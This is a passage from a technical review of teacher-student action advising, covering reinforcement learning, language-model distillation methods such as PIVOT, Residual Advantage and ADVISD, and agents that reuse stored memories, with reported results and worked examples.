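Both measures use *dropout*, which switches off a random part of a network. The program runs the same state through the network 100 times, with different parts switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary. To avoid disturbing the student's own network, Sahir and colleagues apply dropout to a second network that trains on the same data. The student asks the teacher when this network's uncertainty is in about the top 30 percent of recent values and some of the budget is left. If the student gets no answer, it may follow the copy,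 but only if the copy's uncertainty is low. Otherwise it uses its own policy.

The second measure shows only how well the student can predict what the teacher would do, not whether the teacher's advice is good. Suppose A has told B a hundred times to take action 1 in heavy traffic. Because A's answers were consistent, each repetition makes the copy more certain about heavy traffic, even if the advice is bad.

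In five Atari games with ten runs each, the new method did not differ significantly from an earlier one that used only the copy's uncertainty. In Pong, for example, the final scores were 12.3 and 11.4, compared with 6.1 without advice. But final scores can be misleading. In Q*bert, students using the new method finished with 3,654 points, against 2,679 for students without advice, yet in the middle third of training they averaged only 660, against 1,709. Their teacher scored 3,705 on its own, so even a good advisor slowed its students down for much of the run.

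*Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises measures based on the student's own value estimates, because these estimates are unreliable early in training. Its method, A7, trains a separate network to turn each state into a list of features. The network learns by predicting the next state's features from the current state and the chosen action. The student asks for advice when the features of its current state differ enough from the average over all the states it has experienced.

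Wei and colleagues call the comparison a distance, but the printed formula multiplies the two feature lists entry by entry and adds the products, which usually gives a higher number the more alike the lists are. If the average is (1, 0), a familiar state with features (1, 0) scores 1 and a new one with features (0, 1) scores 0, so a student that asks when the score is high would ask about the familiar state instead of the new one. The program may have reversed the sign.

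"Agent-agnostic" means that the comparison does not depend on the student's value estimates. The method still measures which states are new to the student, and it does not examine what the teacher, again a trained agent, knows. A7 also adds a bonus to the student's reward for following advice, which in the Atari games was 0.5 for advice that came directly from the teacher. If B received the same bonus for following A in heavy traffic, action 1 would appear to earn 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, the same reward that action 2 actually earns there.

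With competent teachers, A7 learned fastest in all eight test environments, averaged over five runs each. It scored 0.85 in the game Freeway (higher means faster learning), where the next best method scored 0.69, but in Pong it led by only 0.62 to 0.61. Removing either the selection of states or the bonus made the results worse.

Both methods from 2020 had poor results in the same comparison. RCMP scored 0.27 on a grid task where asking at every step scored 0.85. Advice novelty did well on the grid, at 0.84, but scored slightly below students without advice in Q*bert, Seaquest and a spacecraft-landing task. Both methods use fixed thresholds, and Ilhan and colleagues had warned that such thresholds need careful tuning for each task and budget.

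### Measuring what the advisor has seen

*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the test to the advisor. The teacher computes a score called energy for the student's current state and gives advice only if the score indicates that the state resembles those from its own training. In one experiment, the teacher had trained with the goal in one room of a grid, and the student's goal was in another. On average, states from the teacher's task had higher energy than states from the student's.

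This is the neural counterpart of an advisor that checks its visit count, and it works as long as the score separates familiar states from new ones.

In a task where the teacher had trained with an unlocked door and the student faced a locked one, the paper's records show that the teacher tended to give more advice as training went on, because a student that solves more of the task reaches more of the states the teacher knows. The drawback is that early in training, when the student needs the most help, it is often in states where the teacher has no reliable advice. The method also makes the student less likely to take advice as training continues, so the teacher's influence declines even while the teacher recognises more states.

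### Reusing advice in states where no one gave it

An advisor's silence no longer protects an advisee that stores advice and applies it in other states. Reusing advice only in identical states avoids this problem but is rarely possible. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, found that students limited to such exact reuse reused advice 18 times on average in a pole-balancing task and never in a task with a four-legged robot.

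An earlier method sorted states into groups and reused advice within each group. In a household robot task, it sorted 64-by-64-pixel camera images into only four groups, so the robot could apply the same advice in very different situations.

Liang and Cruz replaced the groups with a network that summarises the last 16 states as a list of numbers. The student looks for stored advice whose summary is very similar to that of its current situation and takes the best matches, up to five. If the advised actions agree well enough, it follows the majority or, for continuous actions such as forces, the average. It reuses advice with a probability that starts at 80 percent and shrinks over time. In the pole-balancing task, the new method raised the number of reuses from about 6,000 with the older method to about 28,000.

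The students learned faster at first, but in a version of the pole task with continuous forces, their performance later suffered, apparently because they kept averaging advice that no longer suited the situation. With the four-legged robot, a looser standard of similarity gave an even better start but prevented the students from settling on a good policy. The method was also sensitive to an advisor that was right only 90 percent of the time. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that the method finds advice for similar states without judging whether the advice is good.

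The measure of similarity can itself reflect gaps in an advisor's experience. The summarising network trains on the teacher's own runs and learns to predict the teacher's actions, so it tends to treat two situations as alike if the teacher does the same thing in both. Liang and Cruz tested this and found a close match in all four tasks. If A were the teacher, the training data would contain no heavy traffic. Even if some were added, A would choose action 1 there too, so training would do little to make the network separate heavy traffic from light.

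One of their teachers also shows why a score earned with advice is a poor guide to an agent's ability. It learned to control the four-legged robot without seeing two of the body's velocity readings, with help from another teacher that could see them. It averaged about 2,500 points per episode with that help, but only about 1,400 alone. The scores that agents broadcast in 2002 could likewise come from epochs in which another agent had guided them.

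### Learning only from advice that paid off

Instead of estimating whether an advisor knows a state, an advisee can look at what happened when the advisor acted there. Nunes had suggested a version of this, in which the advisee imitates an advisor for a while and observes the reward. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TADPO*, let the teacher do the acting, in an off-road driving task. The student learns partly from its own driving and partly from recordings of the teacher's. For each recorded step, it computes

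Δ = R − V

R is the return that followed the teacher's action, meaning the discounted reward over the rest of the recording. V is the return that the student expects from the same state with its own policy. The student learns from the step only under two conditions:

- Δ is above zero, so the teacher did better than the student expects to do.
- The student's probability of taking the action is at most 1.5 times the teacher's. Beyond that, the student has already adopted the behaviour.

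If B knows both kinds of traffic, it expects 0.8 in light and 0.6 in heavy traffic. A's recordings show 0.9 in light traffic, so Δ is 0.1 and B learns from A. If someone put A into heavy traffic and recorded it taking action 1, Δ would be 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 and B would ignore the step. Without such a recording, B would get no advice about heavy traffic. The recordings therefore restore an advantage of Tan's shared episodes, which could not contain advice about states the sender had never visited.

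The first condition depends on the student's own estimate of the return. If B is new to heavy traffic and expects a return of 0, a recorded reward of 0.1 looks like an improvement, and B learns the bad action. B corrects this only once its own experience raises the return it expects. Wu and colleagues train V only on the student's own driving, so the teacher's recordings cannot distort its estimates.

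A slow planning program gave the teacher a waypoint every 6 metres, while the student got one every 80 metres and had to find its own way around ditches and obstacles. The table shows how often each controller reached its goal in simulation.

| Controller | Steep slopes | Obstacles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and teacher, with the simulation paused to plan | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| TADPO student | 75% | 85% | 67% |
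| Best planner fast enough for real driving | 38% | 25% | 27% |
| IQL, learning from the teacher's recordings | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| DAgger, imitating the teacher's answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Student's own learning plus imitation of the teacher | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns cover eight routes each and the third covers 15. (No number of successes out of eight gives 85 percent, so that figure may be a misprint for 88.)

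The last two methods query the teacher about whatever states the student reaches, as the agents did in 2002. Wu and colleagues attribute the methods' failure partly to the student drifting from the teacher's routes into states that the teacher's training did not cover. This resembles ill advice, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the methods also differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues report that learning only when Δ is positive made training more stable and raised the reward, but they give no figures for a version without this condition.

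A student trained only in simulation then drove a real two-ton vehicle. It completed an 800-metre course at an average of 3.4 metres per second, staying within 0.45 metres of the planned line on average. On a shorter course with randomly placed barrels, it covered an average of 71 percent of the distance over 12 runs.

The drawback of this method is that the teacher has to drive first. Wu and colleagues stored up to 100,000 steps of the teacher's driving, and the teacher's planner took about a thousand times as long per decision as the finished student. An advisor that only answers questions doesn't need these recordings. In rare or dangerous conditions, recording the teacher may be as hard as giving the student its own experience.

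*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar comparison without requiring the expert to act first. The student asks for advice when its uncertainty is unusually high, and stops relying on the expert once its own best action would probably bring a higher safety-adjusted return than the expert's. But the student estimates both returns, and its estimates are least reliable in the unfamiliar states where it asks for advice.

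*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a highway driving method that also uses a result to decide when the teacher acts, in this case the student's. At every step, the program computes a safety cost that rises when another vehicle is less than 1.2 seconds away. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 12 metres gives a cost of 0.5. If the cost exceeds a threshold, the teacher takes over until the end of the episode.

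Huang and colleagues do not assume that the teacher is an expert. It had trained in a simpler environment, where it was rewarded only for distance covered. Alone in the new task, it scored 30.37 and crashed in 1 percent of episodes, while an untrained student scored 16.29 and crashed in 75 percent. After training with the teacher's help, the student scored 47.34 and also crashed in 1 percent, so a mediocre advisor can help a student surpass it. But the student's crash rate rose to 9 percent when the surrounding cars followed traffic recorded on a real highway.

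The teacher's low crash rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from episodes that the teacher drove from the start. In training, the teacher took over after the student had come too close to another car. A careful driver may rarely have practised escaping from danger, just as the controllers of 2002 were good at preventing jams but not necessarily at clearing them.

The rule for adjusting the threshold could make this worse. After each stretch of training, the threshold changes by 0.5 × (0.05 − the share of steps that the teacher controlled). If the teacher controlled 25 percent of the steps, the threshold falls by 0.10, and the teacher takes over at smaller signs of danger. This works well when the teacher is good, but if a bad teacher kept the student unsafe, the student would trigger more takeovers and the threshold would keep falling. The asking rule of 2002 allowed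 a similar loop. In the experiments, the teacher's share of control fell quickly, so the loop did not develop.

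## Language-model advisors: guidance on attempts they would not have produced

The highway teacher took over in dangerous positions that its own driving rarely led to. Something similar happens at almost every word when one language model guides another during training, because the teacher has to continue text that the student wrote.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given a question and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the question and the text so far are the state, and the next token is the action. A common training method, *on-policy distillation*, has three steps:

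1. The student writes a complete solution, for example to a maths problem.
2. At every position in that solution, the teacher receives the question and the student's text up to that point and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The usual measure of the difference at one position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token v. The divergence is zero when the two agree. If the student gives "So" 80 percent and "Wait" 20 percent, while the teacher gives them 30 and 70 percent, it is 0.53.

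The student writes the text because training only on its teacher's solutions would give it no practice with its own mistakes. But then the teacher, rather than the student, has to deal with unfamiliar states. If the teacher would choose each of the student's tokens with a probability of 90 percent, the chance that it would write the same 100-token passage is about 1 in 38,000. A count of the teacher's visits to each exact passage would therefore be zero almost everywhere, so the important factor is whether the teacher has trained on similar text.

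### Good solvers on half-finished attempts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, measured how well a teacher model continues a student model's work. They took the student's solutions to problems from five sets of maths competition questions, cut them off at different points, had the teacher finish them and checked the final answers. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, and the student was the base version of the same model, which solves 12.49 percent of the problems alone.

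| Share of the student's attempt already written | Original teacher | Teacher after training on student text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.99% | 54.39% |
| 25% | 32.76% | 50.46% |
| 50% | 28.91% | 49.88% |
| 90% | 22.36% | 47.68% |

The student's success rate averages 12.49 percent wherever an attempt is cut off, because the student is only continuing its own attempts. The teacher's success rate falls as the cut moves later, so its lead shrinks from 48.5 points on a fresh problem to 9.9 points near the end of an attempt. With a second teacher, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the lead fell from 17 points to 7, and ordinary distillation raised the student's score by only 0.62 points.

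This drop could occur because the student's text is unfamiliar, contains errors or is long. The right-hand column helps separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues trained the teacher to continue student attempts, rewarding it for each correct final answer. After this training, the teacher solved half of the problems when it started from half-finished attempts, so the student's text had not made those problems unsolvable. But the teacher may have learned to discard the student's work and start again.

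They also trained another copy of the teacher for just as long on fresh problems. The student reached 31.52 percent when distilled from the original teacher, 31.97 percent from the copy trained on fresh problems, and 35.30 percent from the copy trained on student text. The two trained teachers differed only in where their attempts began, so this comparison is the best evidence here that a teacher's lack of experience with student text harms its guidance. With the DeepSeek teacher, the corresponding advantage was only 0.87 points, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the training runs. They also did not test the teachers on other text of the same length, so they cannot say whether the text has to come from the student.

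Errors in an attempt seem to worsen guidance separately from any effect of unfamiliarity. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used the same model as student and teacher but gave the teacher a reference solution, so the student's attempts should have been familiar to the teacher in style. The teacher still became less accurate the further it had to follow an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, while on successful attempts its accuracy stayed stable or improved. Some of this difference would be expected anyway, because a long piece of a successful attempt already contains most of a correct solution.

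Models can also reach wrong answers after receiving correct text. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) describes models that received part of another model's solution, including the right answer, but often rejected that answer and gave a wrong one.

Asking for less guidance can limit the problem. In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same decline when a teacher continued student solutions. Their method trains the student only on the first 20 percent of each attempt.

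### Residual Advantage and a teacher that keeps learning

Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, limit the teacher's influence by combining it with a program that checks the final answer. The check gives the whole solution a label, which is positive if the solution did better than others and negative if it did worse. The teacher only decides how to divide this credit among the tokens. For a token a that the student chose, its guidance is

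A(a) = [q(a) − p(a)] − Σ p(v) · [q(v) − p(v)]

Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The differences are −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, and their average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.1. Subtracting this average from each difference gives −0.2, 0 and +0.5. The second token counts as neutral, although the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student does, because the larger negative difference for the student's most likely token lowers the average.

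The program then subtracts the solution's average guidance from each token's guidance, multiplies the difference by 10 and adds it to the label from the answer check. Bad guidance therefore cannot change a solution's average label, but it can still mislead the student about individual steps. If the label is −1 and a token's guidance is 0.3 above average, that token ends up with +2.

The teacher never changes in the basic version, RA, but in Co-RA it has a small set of additional weights trained on the same attempts as the student. This training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Chen and Pang intend it to reduce the teacher's bias on solutions it would not have written.

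The students were the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was Qwen3-8B. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of maths problems (MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions) over three training runs. GRPO and REINFORCE++ are ways of turning the answer check into labels.

| Student and algorithm | Answer check only | With frozen teacher (RA) | With adapting teacher (Co-RA) |
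|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, REINFORCE++ | 25.67% | 29.25% | 30.70% |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 27.49% | 29.86% | 31.09% |
| 4B, REINFORCE++ | 33.86% | 37.12% | 38.39% |
| 4B, GRPO | 35.83% | 37.57% | 38.60% |

Letting the teacher adapt added 1.03 to 1.45 points to student accuracy, which rose on every benchmark in every setting. The share of problems that a student solved at least once in eight tries rose in four of twelve comparisons and fell in six. As with the Pac-Man teachers, the better performer was not the better guide, since the frozen teacher was 0.8 to 2.3 points more accurate than the adapted ones.

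The main results compare the adapted teacher only with a frozen one, so they do not isolate the effect of unfamiliar text. The adapted teacher saw the student's attempts, but it also learned from the answer checks and may have become more like the student, which would make its guidance easier to follow. A comparison with a teacher that trained for as long on its own attempts, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, would help separate these effects.

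Chen and Pang also tried stronger guidance. Wherever the teacher's most probable token differed from both the token the student produced and the student's own most probable token, they trained the student on the teacher's token as well. This lowered the accuracy of the 1.7B student trained with RA and REINFORCE++ by about two points at all three strengths they tried, but raised the accuracy of a student that learned only from the teacher by 0.3 points. They did not determine why.

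### When the teacher writes part of the solution

A teacher that only supplies probabilities never acts on its own advice. If the student has made a mistake, the teacher may give a high probability to "Wait", which would begin a correction, but the next word in the training text is still the student's. The teacher must then judge the following position based on the student's text, without the correction it suggested.

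When the student's reasoning is on a wrong path, the teacher's probabilities can also split between correcting the error and continuing that reasoning, which *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) calls "prefix failure". In *PIVOT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show an example from a number puzzle called Survo, where the teacher repeatedly divided its probability between "Wait" and words such as "So" and "Let".

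Their remedy is to let the teacher write the correction. The student writes the first 512 tokens, the teacher continues for up to 4,096, and the student finishes the solution. The student learns from the answer check and, within the teacher's passage only, from the teacher's probabilities. Two attempts in each group of eight get this help. As in the off-road driving experiment, the result shows whether the teacher's contribution worked.

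Yang and colleagues tested this on three logic games that the student, Qwen3-1.7B, could hardly ever solve. The teacher was Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Method | Teacher's contribution | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | None | 0.05 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| POPE | Writes the opening | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
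| LUFFY | Writes one full solution per group | 1.30 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| KDRL | Gives probabilities on the student's text | 41.68 | 13.88 | 2.93 |
| PIVOT | Writes a correction and gives probabilities on it | 72.90 | 25.44 | 8.38 |

Even when the teacher-written openings came only from correct solutions, the student's success rate on Survo was still just 0.14 percent. The rate was 59.05 percent when the student also trained to reproduce the openings. Without that training, the student practised continuing from good positions that it could not reach by itself.

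In another test, Yang and colleagues replaced the student's first 512 tokens with tokens from the teacher and changed nothing else. The student did substantially worse on Minesweeper, even though the teacher was now continuing its own text and its guidance should have been at least as reliable. Guidance on states familiar to the teacher is of little use to a student that never reaches them, so a teacher sometimes has to work from unfamiliar text to be helpful.

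This approach has limits. When the student wrote 2,048 tokens before the teacher took over, success on Minesweeper fell from 19.25 to 12.50 percent (in a version of PIVOT with a different KL measure). One reason was that more solutions reached the length limit before the student could finish. Shorter corrections also worked less well, and spreading the same number of teacher tokens over eight attempts instead of two reduced success on Survo from 50.70 to 33.50 percent.

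Guidance on an already competent student's own text can make the student much worse. Qwen3-4B solved 60.89 percent of the 2024 AIME problems before training and 60.62 percent after training with the answer check alone. With KDRL, it solved only 49.11 percent, while PIVOT raised its score to between 62 and 63 percent. Split probabilities may explain part of the drop with KDRL, but the comparison does not show how much.

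### Which corrections should an advisor learn from?

The advisor in Agrawal, Cui and colleagues' *ADVISD* (2026) is a small language model, Qwen3-8B, that can send a written recommendation to a larger model, the executor, before each step the executor takes. The executor's weights never change. After an imperfect attempt, a separate program reviews it and proposes corrections to the advice that the advisor can learn from.

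Not every correction is useful. In one of the paper's examples, an executor searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identification number, so the booking fails. The review may include advice to look up the number, which would help, and more detailed advice on searching, which would not change the result. Learning the second correction can still change the advisor's advice elsewhere, because the advisor uses the same weights in every situation.

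Agrawal and colleagues analyse this with a model that has two teachers, one for each kind of situation. The advisor chooses between advice 1 and advice 2. In *sensitive* situations, advice 1 succeeds more often. In *insensitive* situations, the choice makes no difference. A single number θ sets the probability of advice 1 everywhere:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Each failure produces a correction with a target for this probability. In their example, the target is 80 percent after a failure in a sensitive situation and 50 percent after one in an insensitive situation. As the advisor improves, it fails less often in sensitive situations but just as often in insensitive ones. Corrections with the 50 percent target therefore make up a growing share of what it learns from and pull the probability back towards 50 percent.

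Their first theorem is that if the advisor learns only from corrections, θ settles at the average of the targets' log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For example, suppose sensitive and insensitive situations are equally common. Advice 1 fails 10 percent of the time in sensitive situations and advice 2 fails 40 percent of the time, while either fails 20 percent of the time in insensitive ones. The advisor then settles at a 67 percent probability of giving advice 1. If it keeps only a quarter of the neutral corrections, it settles at about 75 percent, and its failure rate in sensitive situations falls from 20 to 17.6 percent.

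Discarding both kinds of correction at the same rate would leave the endpoint at 67 percent. A second theorem shows that selective discarding still leads to a better endpoint when the advisor also learns from rewards, though the advisor may learn more slowly at first.

Selection thus skews what the advisor learns, but in this model the skew helps, because a representative sample of failures would contain too many cases in which advice makes no difference. This result assumes that corrections from those cases favour the better advice less strongly than other corrections do. If they favoured it more strongly, removing them would make the advisor worse.

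The real system cannot observe which situations are sensitive, so it takes the executor's recorded response and computes the probability the advisor assigns to each token with and without the advice it gave. The system keeps the correction if the average difference in log-probability is large in either direction. The threshold is set so that only 5 percent of unrelated advice from other tasks would pass in a pilot run. Corrections for cases where the advisor stayed silent skip this test because there is no advice to remove.

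Agrawal and colleagues compared different selections on BFCL-v3, a test of multi-step tool use. The table shows accuracy with two executors, averaged over three training runs for each trained advisor.

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| Trained on rewards only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Rewards and all corrections | 62.7% | 59.7% |
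| Rewards and a random selection | 62.9% | 60.6% |
| Rewards and corrections below the threshold | 61.1% | 58.3% |
| Rewards and corrections above the threshold | 67.8% | 63.1% |

The random selection was designed to keep as many corrections as the threshold would, so the gain does not come just from learning from fewer corrections. On a second benchmark, the corrections above the threshold again gave the best results with both executors. The untrained advisor made both executors slightly worse.

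The test could still create its own gap. If an executor ignored a badly worded warning, the warning would have barely changed its response, and the program might discard the correction even though a clearer warning would have helped. The advisor also cannot learn corrections for conditions that never arose in training, so selection does not solve the original problem of 2002. Its experience is tied to one executor as well. Advisors that Agrawal and colleagues moved between Gemini and Claude did better than advisors trained only on rewards, but worse than advisors trained for the executor they were advising.

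### Agents that reuse stored experience

Some language-model agents keep records of earlier tasks and add the most similar ones to the prompt for a new task, so the records act as the advisor. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this "experience following".

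Researchers tested agents that answer questions about hospital records, plan a car's path and identify network attacks. Each agent started with a small memory. In one condition the memory stayed fixed, in another the agent stored everything it did, and in a third it stored only outputs that passed a comparison with the correct answers. The hospital agent answered 16.89 percent of questions correctly with the fixed memory, 13.04 percent when it stored everything and 38.86 percent when it stored only outputs that passed. The driving agent's success rates in the same three conditions were 40.53, 32.48 and 50.94 percent.

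To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and the gap grew over time for the agent that stored everything. Most of the harm therefore came from copying errors, which the agent then stored and copied again. This resembles ill advice in that the agent relies on a past record more than it should, but here the agent did have experience of such tasks, and that experience was wrong.

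Correct records can do even more harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave an agent records of successful attempts at simulated household tasks, and its success rate fell from 72.4 to 20.1 percent. The records used an older format for some commands. After the researchers rewrote 19 of the 877 lines in the new format, the rate rose to 82.1 percent. A score based on the original attempts would have been high because they had succeeded. The fault lay in the outdated format rather than in which tasks the records covered.

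A case in *STRATA* (2026) looks more like a gap in experience. An agent that had to find a living thing retrieved a procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal, followed it exactly and scored −100. Without a memory, the same agent solved the task. But the repaired system also retrieved experience that pointed in the right direction, so the agent may have failed because it chose the wrong record rather than because it lacked a suitable one.

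Two experiments deliberately gave agents experience from different conditions. Xiong and colleagues divided tasks into three groups by similarity and presented one group at a time, so whenever a new group began, most of the newly stored records came from earlier groups. The agents generally performed about as well as they did with mixed tasks, and the driving agent did slightly better in one set-up. However, these agents could start storing relevant records as soon as the tasks changed, which an advisor that never encounters heavy traffic cannot do.

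*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) moved memories between whole environments. Memories from each of three other environments helped agents on SWE-bench, where they repair software, but lowered their success on AppWorld, where they carry out tasks in simulated apps. The AppWorld result shows that experience from other environments can lower performance, but the experiment does not identify which part of that experience misled the agents.
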